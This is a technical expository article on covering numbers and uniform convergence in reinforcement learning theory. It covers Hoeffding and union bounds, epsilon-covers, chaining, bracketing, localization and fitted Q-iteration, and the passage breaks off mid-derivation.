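# Covering numbers and uniform convergence in reinforcement learning theory

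## Value functions learned from data, and why one-function bounds fail for them

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from the outcomes of its own actions to collect as much reward as possible. Most theoretical bounds on how much data this takes include a term for the size of the function class, the set of candidate functions from which the learner picks its estimates. For an infinite class, the term is usually the logarithm of a covering number, which is the number of functions needed to approximate every member of the class to a chosen accuracy. This term is needed because the algorithms use the same data both to estimate how valuable future states are and to learn which actions lead to those states, and the simplest error bounds in statistics do not allow for this reuse.

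### The decision process and its value functions

Reinforcement learning theory usually models the environment as a Markov decision process. *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Jin et al., 2019) uses the episodic version, in which the agent plays $K$ episodes of $H$ steps each, for a total of $T = KH$ steps. The episode length $H$ is called the horizon. At step $h$ the agent observes a state $s$, takes an action $a$ and receives a reward $r_h(s,a)$ between 0 and 1. The environment then draws the next state $s'$ from a distribution $P_h(\cdot \mid s,a)$, which depends on the current state and action but not on earlier ones. The agent does not know $P_h$ and must learn about it from the transitions it observes. The case with finitely many states and actions, numbering $S$ and $A$ respectively, is called tabular because a table can hold one value for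 each state-action pair.

A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing the action in each state at each step. Its value function $V_h^\pi(s)$ is the expected total reward from step $h$ to the end of the episode when the agent starts in $s$ and follows $\pi$. The function $Q_h^\pi(s,a)$ is the same quantity when the first action is $a$ and the agent follows $\pi$ afterwards. Both lie between 0 and $H$. Some policy is optimal from every state at once, and its values $V^*$ and $Q^*$ satisfy the Bellman optimality equation $Q_h^* = \mathcal{T}_h Q_{h+1}^*$, where $\mathcal{T}_h$ is the Bellman operator:

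$$(\mathcal{T}_h Q)(s,a) = r_h(s,a) + \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim P_h(\cdot \mid s,a)}\Big[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\Big].$$

Value iteration starts from $Q_{H+1} = 0$ and applies the Bellman optimality operator from step $H$ back to step 1. If the transition probabilities are known, it returns $Q^*$ exactly. A learner has only sampled transitions, so it must replace the expectation in the operator with an estimate.

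The discounted variant has no last step. A reward $t$ steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma < 1$, so values cannot exceed $V_{\max} = 1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 for $\gamma = 0.99$. $V_{\max}$ takes the place of the horizon, and the same operator $\mathcal{T}$ applies at every step. Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues show in their textbook draft *Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that applying $\mathcal{T}$ to two functions multiplies the largest gap between them by at most $\gamma$, so applying it repeatedly converges to $Q^*$.

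Theorists score a learner in two ways. Regret adds up what the agent loses while it learns:

$$\text{Regret}(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[V_1^*(s_1^k) - V_1^{\pi_k}(s_1^k)\Big],$$

where $\pi_k$ is the policy in episode $k$ and $s_1^k$ the state in which that episode starts. No agent can lose more than $H$ per episode, so a regret bound of $KH$ is vacuous, while one that grows like $\sqrt{K}$ forces the average loss per episode towards zero. Sample complexity is the number of samples that suffices to find, with probability at least $1-\delta$, a policy within $\varepsilon$ of optimal. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, argues that regret suits long interactions with tolerable mistakes, and that a clinical trial, for example, calls for the second kind of guarantee.

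*Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Azar, Osband and Munos, 2017) proves a regret bound for the tabular case of order $\sqrt{HSAT}$ for large enough $T$, which matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors. The bound grows with the number of states $S$, so it is too large to be useful when the states are camera images or paragraphs of text. Learning algorithms for such problems therefore use a function class $\mathcal{F}$ that generalises from the states in the data to the others, and how large $\mathcal{F}$ can be is a statistical question.

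### Hoeffding's inequality and the step that needs a fixed function

Suppose the learner has tried one action in one state $n$ times, has observed independent next states $s'_1, \dots, s'_n$, and wants the expected value $\mu = \mathbb{E}[V(s')]$ of some function $V$ between 0 and $H$. The obvious estimate is the sample mean. For a fixed $V$, Hoeffding's inequality bounds its error:

$$\Pr\left(\left|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n V(s'_i) - \mu\right| \ge \varepsilon\right) \le 2\exp\left(-\frac{2n\varepsilon^2}{H^2}\right).$$

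Equivalently, the error is at most $H\sqrt{\log(2/\delta)/(2n)}$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $\log$ is the natural logarithm. This is pointwise concentration, and the bound does not depend on the number of states or the size of any function class.

The proof is short. For any $\lambda > 0$, Markov's inequality bounds the probability that the sample mean exceeds $\mu$ by $\varepsilon$:

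$$\Pr\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n V(s'_i) - \mu \ge \varepsilon\right) \le e^{-\lambda n \varepsilon}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\prod_{i=1}^n e^{\lambda (V(s'_i)-\mu)}\right].$$

The next step replaces the expectation of the product with a product of $n$ expectations. Each expectation is at most $e^{\lambda^2H^2/8}$, because $V(s'_i)-\mu$ has mean zero and a range of at most $H$. Choosing $\lambda = 4\varepsilon/H^2$ gives the exponent $-2n\varepsilon^2/H^2$. Applying the same argument to errors in the other direction gives the factor 2.

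Splitting the expectation requires the $n$ factors to be independent, which in turn requires a $V$ that does not depend on the samples. If the learner picks $V$ after seeing the samples, every term $V(s'_i)$ depends on all $n$ draws through the choice of $V$, and the terms $V(s'_i) - \mu$ may no longer have mean zero. A more general version, the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, replaces independence with the weaker condition that each new deviation has mean zero given everything before it. It applies to exploration, where the number of visits to a state is random, but not to a $V$ that depends on the samples being averaged.

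The bound can fail badly when $V$ depends on the sample. Let the action lead to one of 100 states with equal probability, let $V$ take values between 0 and 1, and let $n = 10$. For a $V$ fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the error by 0.43 with probability at least 95%. Suppose instead that $V$ is chosen after the draw to be 1 on every state that occurred in the sample and 0 on the rest. Its sample mean is 1, but its true mean is at most 0.10 because at most ten of the 100 states occurred. The error is therefore at least 0.90 on every draw. More data need not help if there are also more states. With 1,000 samples and a million states, the inequality gives a bound of 0.043 for a fixed $V$, while the same construction gives an error of at least 0.999.

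### How value iteration creates the dependence

Value iteration can produce the function from the example on its own. Take a process with two steps. The first gives no reward and leads to one of 100 states uniformly at random, and in the second, every state gives a reward of 1. After ten episodes, a learner that stores 0 for states without data has a table $\hat V_2$ that is 1 at the visited states and 0 elsewhere. The learner then averages $\hat V_2$ over the same ten transitions and gets 1, whereas the Bellman operator applied to $\hat V_2$ gives at most 0.10.

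The final estimate is correct here because the true value of the first step is 1 and two errors cancel, but a proof cannot rely on such cancellation. Jamieson's lecture *Linear Function Approximation* shows that the loss of the learned policy is at most twice the sum over steps of the largest one-step error $|\hat Q_h - \mathcal{T}_h \hat Q_{h+1}|$, and in the example that error is at least 0.90. The bias can also be downward. The algorithm of Azar and colleagues assigns the maximum value $H$ to actions without data to encourage exploration, so unvisited states look best and the sample mean tends to fall below the true mean.

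The same thing happens when the learner fits a function instead of filling in a table. In the algorithm of Jin and colleagues, each new episode begins with a backward sweep over the steps. At step $h$ the learner runs a regression on all earlier episodes, and the target for episode $\tau$ is

$$r_h(s_h^\tau, a_h^\tau) + \max_{a} \hat Q_{h+1}(s_{h+1}^\tau, a).$$

The next state $s_{h+1}^\tau$ is the random sample in this regression, but it was also an input to the previous regression in the sweep, which produced $\hat Q_{h+1}$. The function inside the target therefore depends on the sample at which the learner evaluates it. *Learning Dynamic Mechanisms in Unknown Environments* (2022) identifies this as the obstacle to using concentration inequalities directly, because the estimate for step $h+1$ depends on the step-$h$ data through the later steps of the same trajectories.

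Data reuse is even clearer with a fixed dataset. Fitted Q-iteration, which Chen and Jiang analyse in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2019), works in the discounted setting on a set of tuples $(s,a,r,s')$. Each iteration regresses $r + \gamma \max_{a'} f_{k-1}(s',a')$ on $(s,a)$, where $f_{k-1}$ was itself fitted to the same tuples.

A pointwise bound applies to the optimal value function $V^*$ because $V^*$ is a property of the decision process and does not change with the data. Agarwal and colleagues give both a pointwise and a uniform bound for the tabular case. After $N$ visits to a state and action, the error in the estimated mean of $V^*_{h+1}$ is at most $2H\sqrt{\log(SAHK/\delta)/N}$. Their bound for all functions from states to $[0,H]$ at once is $8H\sqrt{S\log(SAHK/\delta)/N}$, which is 400 times as large when there are 10,000 states. *A Reduction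 from Reinforcement Learning to No-Regret Online Learning* (2019) also separates its error terms this way, using a martingale bound for the quantity that the decision process fixes and a union bound for the one that depends on the learning.

Fresh data would also remove the dependence. Jamieson assumes that $\hat Q_{h+1}$ is independent of the step-$h$ samples and ensures this by drawing a new batch for every step, which multiplies the number of samples by $H$. This is easy with a simulator, but a learner with one fixed dataset would have to split it into $H$ parts. Most analyses instead keep the dataset whole and accept that they need a bound that holds over the entire class.

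### The union bound over a finite class

Suppose the learner commits to a finite class $\mathcal{F}$ of functions with values in $[0,H]$ before any data arrive. For each member, the probability of an error of $\varepsilon$ or more is at most $2\exp(-2n\varepsilon^2/H^2)$. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, whether or not the events are independent. So the probability that any member of $\mathcal{F}$ has such an error is at most $|\mathcal{F}|$ times as large. Setting that product equal to $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and for every $f$ in $\mathcal{F}$ at once,

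$$\left|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n f(s'_i) - \mathbb{E}[f(s')]\right| \le H\sqrt{\frac{\log|\mathcal{F}| + \log(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

This is uniform convergence. It holds for whichever member the learner ends up with, however the choice depended on the data.

The required sample size grows with $\log|\mathcal{F}|$ rather than $|\mathcal{F}|$ because the Hoeffding bound falls exponentially in $n$. Every additional $H^2/(2\varepsilon^2)$ samples divide the bound for each function by $e \approx 2.72$, so a class $e$ times as large needs only that many more samples. Chebyshev's inequality, which uses only the variance, bounds the failure probability for each function by $H^2/(4n\varepsilon^2)$, so a union bound would require a sample size proportional to $|\mathcal{F}|$.

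In the example with 100 states, take $\mathcal{F}$ to be all functions with values 0 and 1. There are $2^{100}$ of them, about $10^{30}$, but the natural logarithm of that number is only 69. At $n = 10$ and 95% confidence, the uniform bound is 1.9, which is vacuous because the error of a function between 0 and 1 can't exceed 1. No bound below 0.90 could hold for the whole class at this sample size, since it contains a function with an error of 0.90. At $n = 1{,}000$, the bound is 0.19 and holds for all the functions at once. On a typical draw of that size, the largest error in the class is about 0.12.

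One bound can cover several classes. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Additional Covering Distributions* (2023) requires estimates that hold for every pair of a value function from a class $\mathcal{Q}$ and a weighting function from a class $\mathcal{W}$. It applies Hoeffding's inequality to each pair with failure probability $\delta/(|\mathcal{Q}||\mathcal{W}|)$, so the class sizes appear in the result only through $\log(2|\mathcal{Q}||\mathcal{W}|/\delta)$.

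The argument requires the class to contain every function the algorithm could return, including any exploration bonus or truncation applied to its estimates. Proofs include an explicit check of this condition, as in the covering lemma of *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026). Such classes are usually infinite, so a bound that depends on $\log|\mathcal{F}|$ is vacuous. Proofs can instead apply the union bound to an epsilon-cover, a finite set with a member close to every function in the class, and then extend the result to the rest of the class. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) does this with the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality.

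### Three assumptions about the class and the data

Uniform convergence controls only sampling error. To prove that the learned policy is good, researchers also make assumptions about which functions the class contains and which states and actions the data cover. Chen and Jiang define the three most common assumptions.

Realizability means that the class contains the optimal value function: $Q^* \in \mathcal{F}$. A larger class can only make this easier to satisfy.

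A function class $\mathcal{F}$ is Bellman complete if $\mathcal{T}f \in \mathcal{F}$ for every $f \in \mathcal{F}$, where $\mathcal{T}$ is the Bellman operator. Fitted Q-iteration relies on this property because it ensures that the target function of each regression is in $\mathcal{F}$. Adding a function $g$ to the class can break completeness, because $\mathcal{T}g$ may lie outside the enlarged class.

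Concentrability limits the mismatch between the dataset and the policies the learner might consider. If the state–action pairs in the data follow a distribution $\mu$, concentrability requires a constant $C$ such that, at every step, every policy reaches each pair with probability at most $C$ times that pair's probability under $\mu$. If a pair makes up 1% of the data and some policy reaches it with probability 1/2 at some step, $C$ is at least 50.

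## How an epsilon-cover extends a bound from one function to a whole class

An epsilon-cover extends the union bound to infinite classes because functions that are close have similar errors. If two functions differ by at most 0.01 everywhere, their expected values differ by at most 0.01, and so do their means on any sample.

An $\varepsilon$-cover of $\mathcal{F}$ in the supremum norm is a finite set of functions $f_1, \dots, f_N$ such that every $f \in \mathcal{F}$ has some $f_j$ with $|f(x) - f_j(x)| \le \varepsilon$ at every input $x$. The covering number $N(\varepsilon)$ is the size of the smallest such set. Its natural logarithm, the metric entropy, replaces $\log|\mathcal{F}|$ in the bound.

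### The covering lemma

Let the functions in $\mathcal{F}$ take values in an interval of width $B$, and let $x_1, \dots, x_n$ be independent draws from one distribution. For any $\varepsilon$ fixed before the data arrive, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every $f \in \mathcal{F}$ satisfies

$$\left|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n f(x_i) - \mathbb{E}[f(x)]\right| \le 2\varepsilon + B\sqrt{\frac{\log(2N(\varepsilon)/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

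The proof starts from a smallest cover. Its members do not depend on the data, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to each of them, and the probability that a given member has an error of $t$ or more is at most $2\exp(-2nt^2/B^2)$. If a member takes values outside the interval, clipping those values to the interval does not increase its distance from the functions it covers, so the same width $B$ can be used for the cover.

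By a union bound over the $N(\varepsilon)$ members of the cover, the probability that at least one has an error of $t$ or more is at most $2N(\varepsilon)\exp(-2nt^2/B^2)$. This bound equals $\delta$ when $t$ is the square-root term in the lemma.

The last step deals with the rest of the class. For any $f \in \mathcal{F}$, let $f_j$ be a member of the cover within $\varepsilon$ of it. By the triangle inequality, the error of $f$ is at most

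$$\left|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \big(f(x_i) - f_j(x_i)\big)\right| + \left|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n f_j(x_i) - \mathbb{E}[f_j(x)]\right| + \Big|\mathbb{E}[f_j(x) - f(x)]\Big|.$$

The outer terms are each at most $\varepsilon$, and the middle term is less than $t$. This step involves no probability, so the bound holds for every $f \in \mathcal{F}$ at once. Kakade, in *Uniform and Empirical Covering Numbers*, proves a lemma of this form and then minimizes the right-hand side over $\varepsilon$, which is valid because $N(\varepsilon)$ does not depend on the sample.

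### A linear example and the choice of epsilon

One example is the class of functions $f_w(x) = \langle w, \phi(x)\rangle$, where the weight vector $w$ and the feature vector $\phi(x)$ each have $d = 20$ entries and length at most 1. Their values lie in $[-1,1]$, so $B = 2$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $f_w$ and $f_{w'}$ never differ by more than the distance between $w$ and $w'$, so an $\epsilon$-cover of the unit ball of weights gives an $\epsilon$-cover of the functions.

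We can bound the number of points this takes by comparing volumes. We place points in the ball one at a time, each more than $\varepsilon$ from all earlier ones, until no more fit. Every $w$ is then within $\varepsilon$ of some point. Balls of radius $\varepsilon/2$ around the points do not overlap, and all lie inside a ball of radius $1 + \varepsilon/2$, so there are at most $(1+2/\varepsilon)^d$ points.

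For $\varepsilon = 0.01$ this gives $\log N(\varepsilon) \le 20\log 201 \approx 106$, although the cover may have $10^{46}$ members. With $\delta = 0.05$, the statistical term for the whole class falls to 0.05 at about 88,000 samples, about 30 times the roughly 3,000 needed for one function fixed in advance. Rounding adds another 0.02 to the error.

A smaller $\varepsilon$ would reduce the rounding error, and each halving adds only about $d \log 2$ to the log covering number, here 14 on top of 106. At 88,000 samples, the total bound is 0.070 for $\varepsilon = 0.01$, 0.061 for $\varepsilon = 0.002$ (close to the best choice), and 0.075 for $\varepsilon = 1/n$. Many proofs therefore skip the optimisation and set $\varepsilon$ to $1/n$, as in the uniform bound that *On the Convergence of Multicalibration Gradient Boosting* (2026) uses. The rounding error is then negligible, and the cover contributes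 a factor of order $\log n$ under the square root. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) instead picks the $\varepsilon$ that minimises $\log N(\varepsilon) + 2n\varepsilon$, which for a linear class is about $d/(2n)$. If a proof multiplies the rounding error by the horizon or the number of episodes, $\varepsilon$ can shrink by the same factor, which adds only a term logarithmic in that factor to the log covering number.

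### Growth rates for the main kinds of class

How much a smaller $\varepsilon$ increases the sampling-error term depends on how fast $\log N(\varepsilon)$ grows as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. The table gives this growth for four kinds of class, along with the error bound from the covering lemma for a good choice of $\varepsilon$, omitting constants and the dependence on $\delta$.

| Class | $\log N(\varepsilon)$ | Uniform error | Data needed to halve the error |
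|---|---|---|---|
| Finite | $\log\lvert\mathcal{F}\rvert$ | $\sqrt{\log\lvert\mathcal{F}\rvert/n}$ | 4 times as much |
| Tabular, values in $[0,1]$ | $SA\log(1/\varepsilon)$ | $\sqrt{SA\log n/n}$ | slightly over 4 times |
| Linear, $d$ features | $d\log(1+2/\varepsilon)$ | $\sqrt{d\log n/n}$ | slightly over 4 times |
| Smooth, $m$ variables, $k$ bounded derivatives | order $(1/\varepsilon)^p$ with $p = m/k$ | $n^{-1/(2+p)}$ | $2^{2+p}$ times |

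The tabular entry comes from rounding each of the $SA$ table cells to a grid. With 100 states, 4 actions and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the log covering number is about 1,600. A value function of the state alone has only $S$ cells, which explains the factor $S$ in the uniform tabular bound of Agarwal and colleagues.

A learner that only needs the average reward in each cell does not need a cover of whole tables, because those averages are fixed quantities. Ji, Di and colleagues (2026) study such a problem, with $S$ contexts and $A$ actions but no transitions, in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*. They point out that an uncertainty penalty sized for the whole class is too large for this problem. With a union bound over the cells, the penalty contains $\log(2SA/\delta)$, which is about 10 in the example for $\delta = 0.05$.

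*Empirical entropy, minimax regret and minimax risk* (Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tsybakov, 2013) gives the exponent $p = m/k$ for smooth functions of $m$ variables with $k$ bounded derivatives. Halving $\varepsilon$ multiplies the log covering number by $2^p$, so the choice of $\varepsilon$ has to balance rounding error against statistical error. With ten variables, halving the error takes 4,096 times as much data if one derivative is bounded ($p = 10$), but only 8 times as much if ten are ($p = 1$). Kernel classes can behave like linear or smooth classes, depending on the kernel. Networks with bounded weights resemble linear classes, with the number of weights in place of $d$.

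### Measuring distance on the sample

Requiring a cover in the supremum norm can be far too strict. For example, a threshold function on $[0,1]$ equals 1 when $x \ge a$ and 0 otherwise. Any two such functions differ by 1 at the points between their thresholds, so no function is within 0.4 of both, and $N(0.4)$ is infinite. On $n$ given points, however, threshold functions produce at most $n+1$ different patterns of values.

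Kakade's alternative is to cover the vectors $(f(x_1), \dots, f(x_n))$ and to ask for closeness only on average over the sample:

$$\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n |v_i - f(x_i)|^q\right)^{1/q} \le \varepsilon.$$

The resulting covering number $N_q(\varepsilon)$ is never larger than the one in the supremum norm. For thresholds and $q = 1$, roughly $1/(2\varepsilon)$ vectors are enough, however large $n$ is. More generally, the covering number of a class of two-valued functions can be bounded using its VC dimension $d$, the largest number of points on which the class produces every possible pattern. Thresholds have $d = 1$. *Uniform convergence at optimal rate and scale* (Alon, Hanneke and colleagues, 2026) cites a bound of $(C/\varepsilon)^d$, where $C$ is a constant, which does not depend on $n$.

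Such a cover depends on the sample, so Hoeffding's inequality no longer applies directly to its members. The standard fix is symmetrization, which goes back to Vapnik and Chervonenkis and introduces a second, imaginary sample of $n$ points, called the ghost sample. If a function's sample mean is far from its true mean, it is usually also far from its mean on the ghost sample. Flipping a coin for each $i$ to decide whether to swap the $i$-th points of the two samples does not change their joint distribution. Conditional on the $2n$ points, the cover is fixed and only the coin flips are random, so Hoeffding's inequality applies again.

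Measuring the entropy on the sample makes the constant in the bound larger. For functions with values in $[-R,R]$, the covering lemma multiplies the entropy by $2R^2/\varepsilon^2$ to get a sufficient sample size, while a lemma in *Scale-Sensitive Shattering* (2026) multiplies the entropy measured on the sample by $128R^2/\varepsilon^2$.

### Rademacher complexity and chaining

The coin flips also lead to a measure of class size that requires no cover. The Rademacher complexity of a class is the largest average agreement its members can reach with random signs $\sigma_i = \pm 1$:

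$$\hat{\mathcal{R}}_n(\mathcal{F}) = \mathbb{E}_\sigma\,\sup_{f \in \mathcal{F}}\,\frac{\sigma_1 f(x_1) + \dots + \sigma_n f(x_n)}{n}.$$

The Rademacher complexity of a class is 0 if the class contains a single function, and 1 if its functions take values in $[-1,1]$ and can match every pattern of signs on the sample. On average over samples, the largest gap between the true mean and sample mean of any function in the class is at most twice the Rademacher complexity. Kakade uses a cover to show that this complexity is at most $\varepsilon + \sqrt{2\log N_1(\varepsilon)/n}$ for functions with values in $[-1,1]$.

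In the linear example, a direct calculation gives a much better bound than the cover. The supremum over $w$ is the length of the vector $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \sigma_i\phi(x_i)$, and its expected length is at most $1/\sqrt{n}$ in any dimension. With a term added for the confidence level, this calculation shows that about 8,000 samples bring the uniform error to 0.05, compared with 88,000 from the cover. Most of the thirtyfold increase in sample size therefore comes from the method of proof rather than the class. But the calculation requires functions that are linear in $w$, and the value functions of exploring agents usually are not, because they contain a maximum over actions and an exploration bonus.

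Chaining reduces the waste in the cover itself. The covering lemma charges every member of a fine cover for the full range $B$, even though neighbouring members have nearly equal errors. Chaining uses a sequence of covers with radii 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, and writes each function as a sum of steps from one approximation to the next. A step between radii $2^{-i+1}$ and $2^{-i}$ has length at most $3 \cdot 2^{-i}$. The finer covers allow many more possible steps, but each step is so short that its random error is small. Summing over the levels gives Dudley's bound, which Alon and colleagues state for functions with values in $[-1,1]$ and any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 as

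$$\hat{\mathcal{R}}_n(\mathcal{F}) \le 4\alpha + \frac{10}{\sqrt{n}}\int_0^1 \sqrt{\log N_2(\alpha + t)}\,dt.$$

*AI4SLT* (2026) includes a proof of a general form of Dudley's bound in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step.

For linear classes the integral is finite even at $\alpha = 0$, so the error is of order $\sqrt{d/n}$ without the $\log n$. This gain is only theoretical. With the constants above, chaining bounds the uniform error in the linear example by about 0.4 at 88,000 samples, compared with 0.07 from a single cover, and it gives the smaller bound only beyond $10^{150}$ samples. For smooth classes the gain matters in practice because chaining improves the exponent of $n$. The error falls as $n^{-1/2}$ when $p < 2$ and as $n^{-1/p}$ when $p > 2$, so for $p = 1$ chaining improves the rate from $n^{-1/3}$ to $n^{-1/2}$.

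The term $4\alpha$ matters for classes that have small covers only down to a certain radius, and more data cannot reduce it. Alon and colleagues lower the coefficient from 4 to 1, which is the best possible, by choosing the covers at successive radii jointly so that the steps between them shrink towards zero.

### Brackets for likelihoods

Some reinforcement learning algorithms estimate the transition probabilities instead of a value function, and choose the model under which the observed transitions are most likely. The rounding step then fails because log-likelihoods have no lower limit. If one model assigns probability 0.001 to an observed next state and another assigns it probability 0, the probabilities differ by only 0.001, but the log-likelihoods are $-6.9$ and minus infinity.

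Brackets avoid this problem. An $\varepsilon$-bracket is a pair of functions $l \le u$ at distance at most $\varepsilon$, and it contains every $f$ with $l \le f \le u$. The bracketing number $N_{[\,]}(\varepsilon)$ is the smallest number of brackets needed to contain the whole class. Because $f \le u$ at every data point, the log-likelihood of $f$ cannot exceed that of $u$. *The Benefits of Being Distributional* (2023) applies the union bound to the upper functions, then uses this inequality to extend the result to every $f$ in the class. The result bounds the squared Hellinger distance between the fitted distribution $p$ and the true distribution $q$, which is the sum of $(\sqrt{p} - \sqrt{q})^2$ over outcomes.

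According to *Optimistic MLE* (2022), the bracketing number is in general at least as large as the ordinary covering number. The bracketing number can be finite even when the supremum-norm covering number is infinite, as it is for threshold functions under a fixed distribution of inputs. Shifting each member of a supremum-norm cover up and down by $\varepsilon$ always produces brackets of width $2\varepsilon$.

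*Reinforcement learning for quantum processes with memory* (2026) builds its brackets from a grid over the model's parameters, raising the density at each grid point until it lies above the density of every nearby model. The grid spacing must shrink exponentially with trajectory length, but the logarithm of the number of grid points grows only linearly with that length, up to a log factor.

### Localization and the faster rate for squared loss

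The covering lemma cannot give an error below order $1/\sqrt{n}$, because the error is already of that order for a single function with constant variance. A better bound holds for least-squares regression, because functions close to the true function have excess losses with small variance.

Let outcomes $y$ and predictions lie in $[0,1]$, let $\mathcal{F}$ be finite, and let it contain the true regression function $f^*(x) = \mathbb{E}[y \mid x]$. The excess loss of $f$ at one data point is

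$$Z_f = (f(x)-y)^2 - (f^*(x)-y)^2 = \big(f(x)-f^*(x)\big)\big(f(x)+f^*(x)-2y\big).$$

Its mean is the squared error $\mathbb{E}[(f-f^*)^2]$. The second factor is at most 2 in absolute value, so the variance of $Z_f$ is at most $4\,\mathbb{E}[Z_f]$. Bernstein's inequality has the standard deviation in its leading term where Hoeffding's has the range. Combined with a union bound, it gives for every $f$ at once, with $L = \log(|\mathcal{F}|/\delta)$,

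$$\mathbb{E}[Z_f] \le \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n Z_{f,i} + \sqrt{\frac{8\,\mathbb{E}[Z_f]\,L}{n}} + \frac{2L}{3n}.$$

The least-squares fit has the smallest loss on the sample, so its average excess loss there is at most zero. Dropping that term and solving the inequality gives $\mathbb{E}[Z_f] \le 10L/n$. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) gives this fast rate, $\log|\mathcal{F}|/n$, for squared loss and a slow rate, $\sqrt{\log|\mathcal{F}|/n}$, for a general bounded loss.

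Both rates refer to the squared error. The typical prediction error is the square root of the squared error, so it falls as $n^{-1/2}$ under the fast rate but only as $n^{-1/4}$ under the slow one. This matters in reinforcement learning because the loss of a policy depends on errors in the value function, not on their squares.

Localization achieves the same result for infinite classes. Bartlett, Bousquet and Mendelson (2005), in *Local Rademacher complexities*, observe that the ordinary Rademacher complexity includes functions that a sensible algorithm would never return. They compute it only over functions within squared distance $r$ of the best one, and the error bound is then of the order of the $r$ at which this local complexity equals $r$. In a $d$-dimensional linear class, the local complexity is of order $\sqrt{dr/n}$, which equals $r$ at $r = d/n$. The argument requires the variance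 of the excess loss to be at most a constant times its mean. For squared loss, this holds if the functions are bounded and the class is convex.

For classes with $\log N(\varepsilon)$ of order $(1/\varepsilon)^p$, Rakhlin and colleagues obtain a squared error of order $n^{-2/(2+p)}$ when the class contains the true function. When it does not, the excess error over the best function in the class falls at the same rate for $p < 2$, but their bound slows to $n^{-1/p}$ for $p > 2$. *Risk Bounds and Rademacher Complexity in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Duan, Jin and Li, 2021) applies both ordinary and local Rademacher bounds to fitted Q-iteration.

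### Data gathered adaptively

An exploring agent's data are not independent draws, because what it has seen so far determines which states it visits next. For such data, the proof of the covering lemma only needs to replace Hoeffding's inequality with the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality. The union bound and the rounding step do not depend on how the agent gathered the data. *Online V-Learning with Adaptive Longitudinal Data* (2026) proves uniform convergence in this way, using a finite net over the parameters.

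The fast rate for squared loss also holds on adaptive data for finite classes and supremum-norm covers, because Freedman's inequality can replace the Bernstein inequality used for independent data. *Inference on the Value of Policy Improvement in Adaptive Experiments* (2026) explains that chaining on adaptive data is easier with brackets, because every function lies between two known functions whose difference is small on average. A cover based on VC dimension does not provide such pairs, so the proof needs a further martingale argument.

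Bounds based on ordinary Rademacher complexity or on covers measured on the sample rely on symmetrization, which fails when an agent's observations affect its later actions. If the fifth observation were swapped for an independent copy, the agent might have acted differently afterwards, and the sixth observation would no longer come from the same distribution.

In *Online Learning via Sequential Complexities*, Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari (2010) replace the list of $T$ inputs with a binary tree of depth $T$. Each node holds an input, and a random sign at each step decides which branch comes next, so later inputs can depend on earlier outcomes. A sequential $\alpha$-cover is a set of trees with numbers at their nodes. For every function in the class and every path from the root, some tree in the set must have numbers that differ from the function's values by at most $\alpha$ on average along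 that path. Different paths may use different trees. The earlier results have direct counterparts. The sequential Rademacher complexity is at most $\alpha + \sqrt{2\log N_1(\alpha)/T}$, where $N_1(\alpha)$ is the smallest number of trees in such a cover, and Dudley's integral also has a sequential version.

The sequential covering number can be much larger than the ordinary one. An example is the class of thresholds on a tree of depth $T$ with 1/2 at the root, 1/4 and 3/4 below it, and further levels that keep halving the intervals. Each of the $2^T$ possible label sequences agrees with some threshold along its own path. A covering tree can match the labels exactly on only one path, so an exact cover needs $2^T$ trees. The logarithm of this number grows in proportion to $T$, which makes the bound vacuous. By contrast, there are only $T+1$ patterns to cover on $T$ points fixed in advance.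 The Littlestone dimension of a class is the depth of the largest tree that the class can label in every way. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023) uses thresholds to show that this dimension can be infinite when the VC dimension is 1.

This is a worst case over all sequences, and an agent in a Markov decision process faces a milder case because its next states come from fixed distributions. A supremum-norm cover is also a sequential cover of the same size, because its members stay close to the functions they represent on every path. For linear classes and others with a small $N(\varepsilon)$, the bounds are therefore almost no larger when the data are adaptive, and proofs about exploration usually use the supremum norm directly.

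## Fitted Q-iteration: how class size enters learning from a fixed dataset

Unlike an exploring agent, a learner with a fixed dataset can't collect the data it lacks. Chen and Jiang analyse a standard version of this problem, in which the dataset holds $n$ tuples $(s,a,r,s')$ and the pairs $(s,a)$ are drawn independently from a distribution $\mu$. The learner has a finite class $\mathcal{F}$ of functions with values in $[0,V_{\max}]$.

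Fitted Q-iteration starts from any $f_0 \in \mathcal{F}$ and runs one least-squares regression per round, always on the same tuples:

$$f_k = \arg\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{(s,a,r,s')}\Big(f(s,a) - r - \gamma \max_{a'} f_{k-1}(s',a')\Big)^2.$$

After the last round the learner follows the greedy policy of $f_k$, which takes the action with the largest $f_k(s,a)$ in each state.

### One union bound for all rounds

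If the target function $f'$ is fixed before the data are collected, each round is ordinary regression. The targets $r + \gamma \max_{a'} f'(s',a')$ lie in $[0,V_{\max}]$, and their mean given $(s,a)$ is $(\mathcal{T}f')(s,a)$. Under Bellman completeness, $\mathcal{T}f'$ is in $\mathcal{F}$, so the fast rate for squared loss applies.

In the algorithm, however, $f' = f_{k-1}$ came from the same tuples. The bound therefore has to hold for whichever target function the algorithm uses, as well as for whichever regressor it returns. Chen and Jiang define an excess loss for every pair $(f,f')$,

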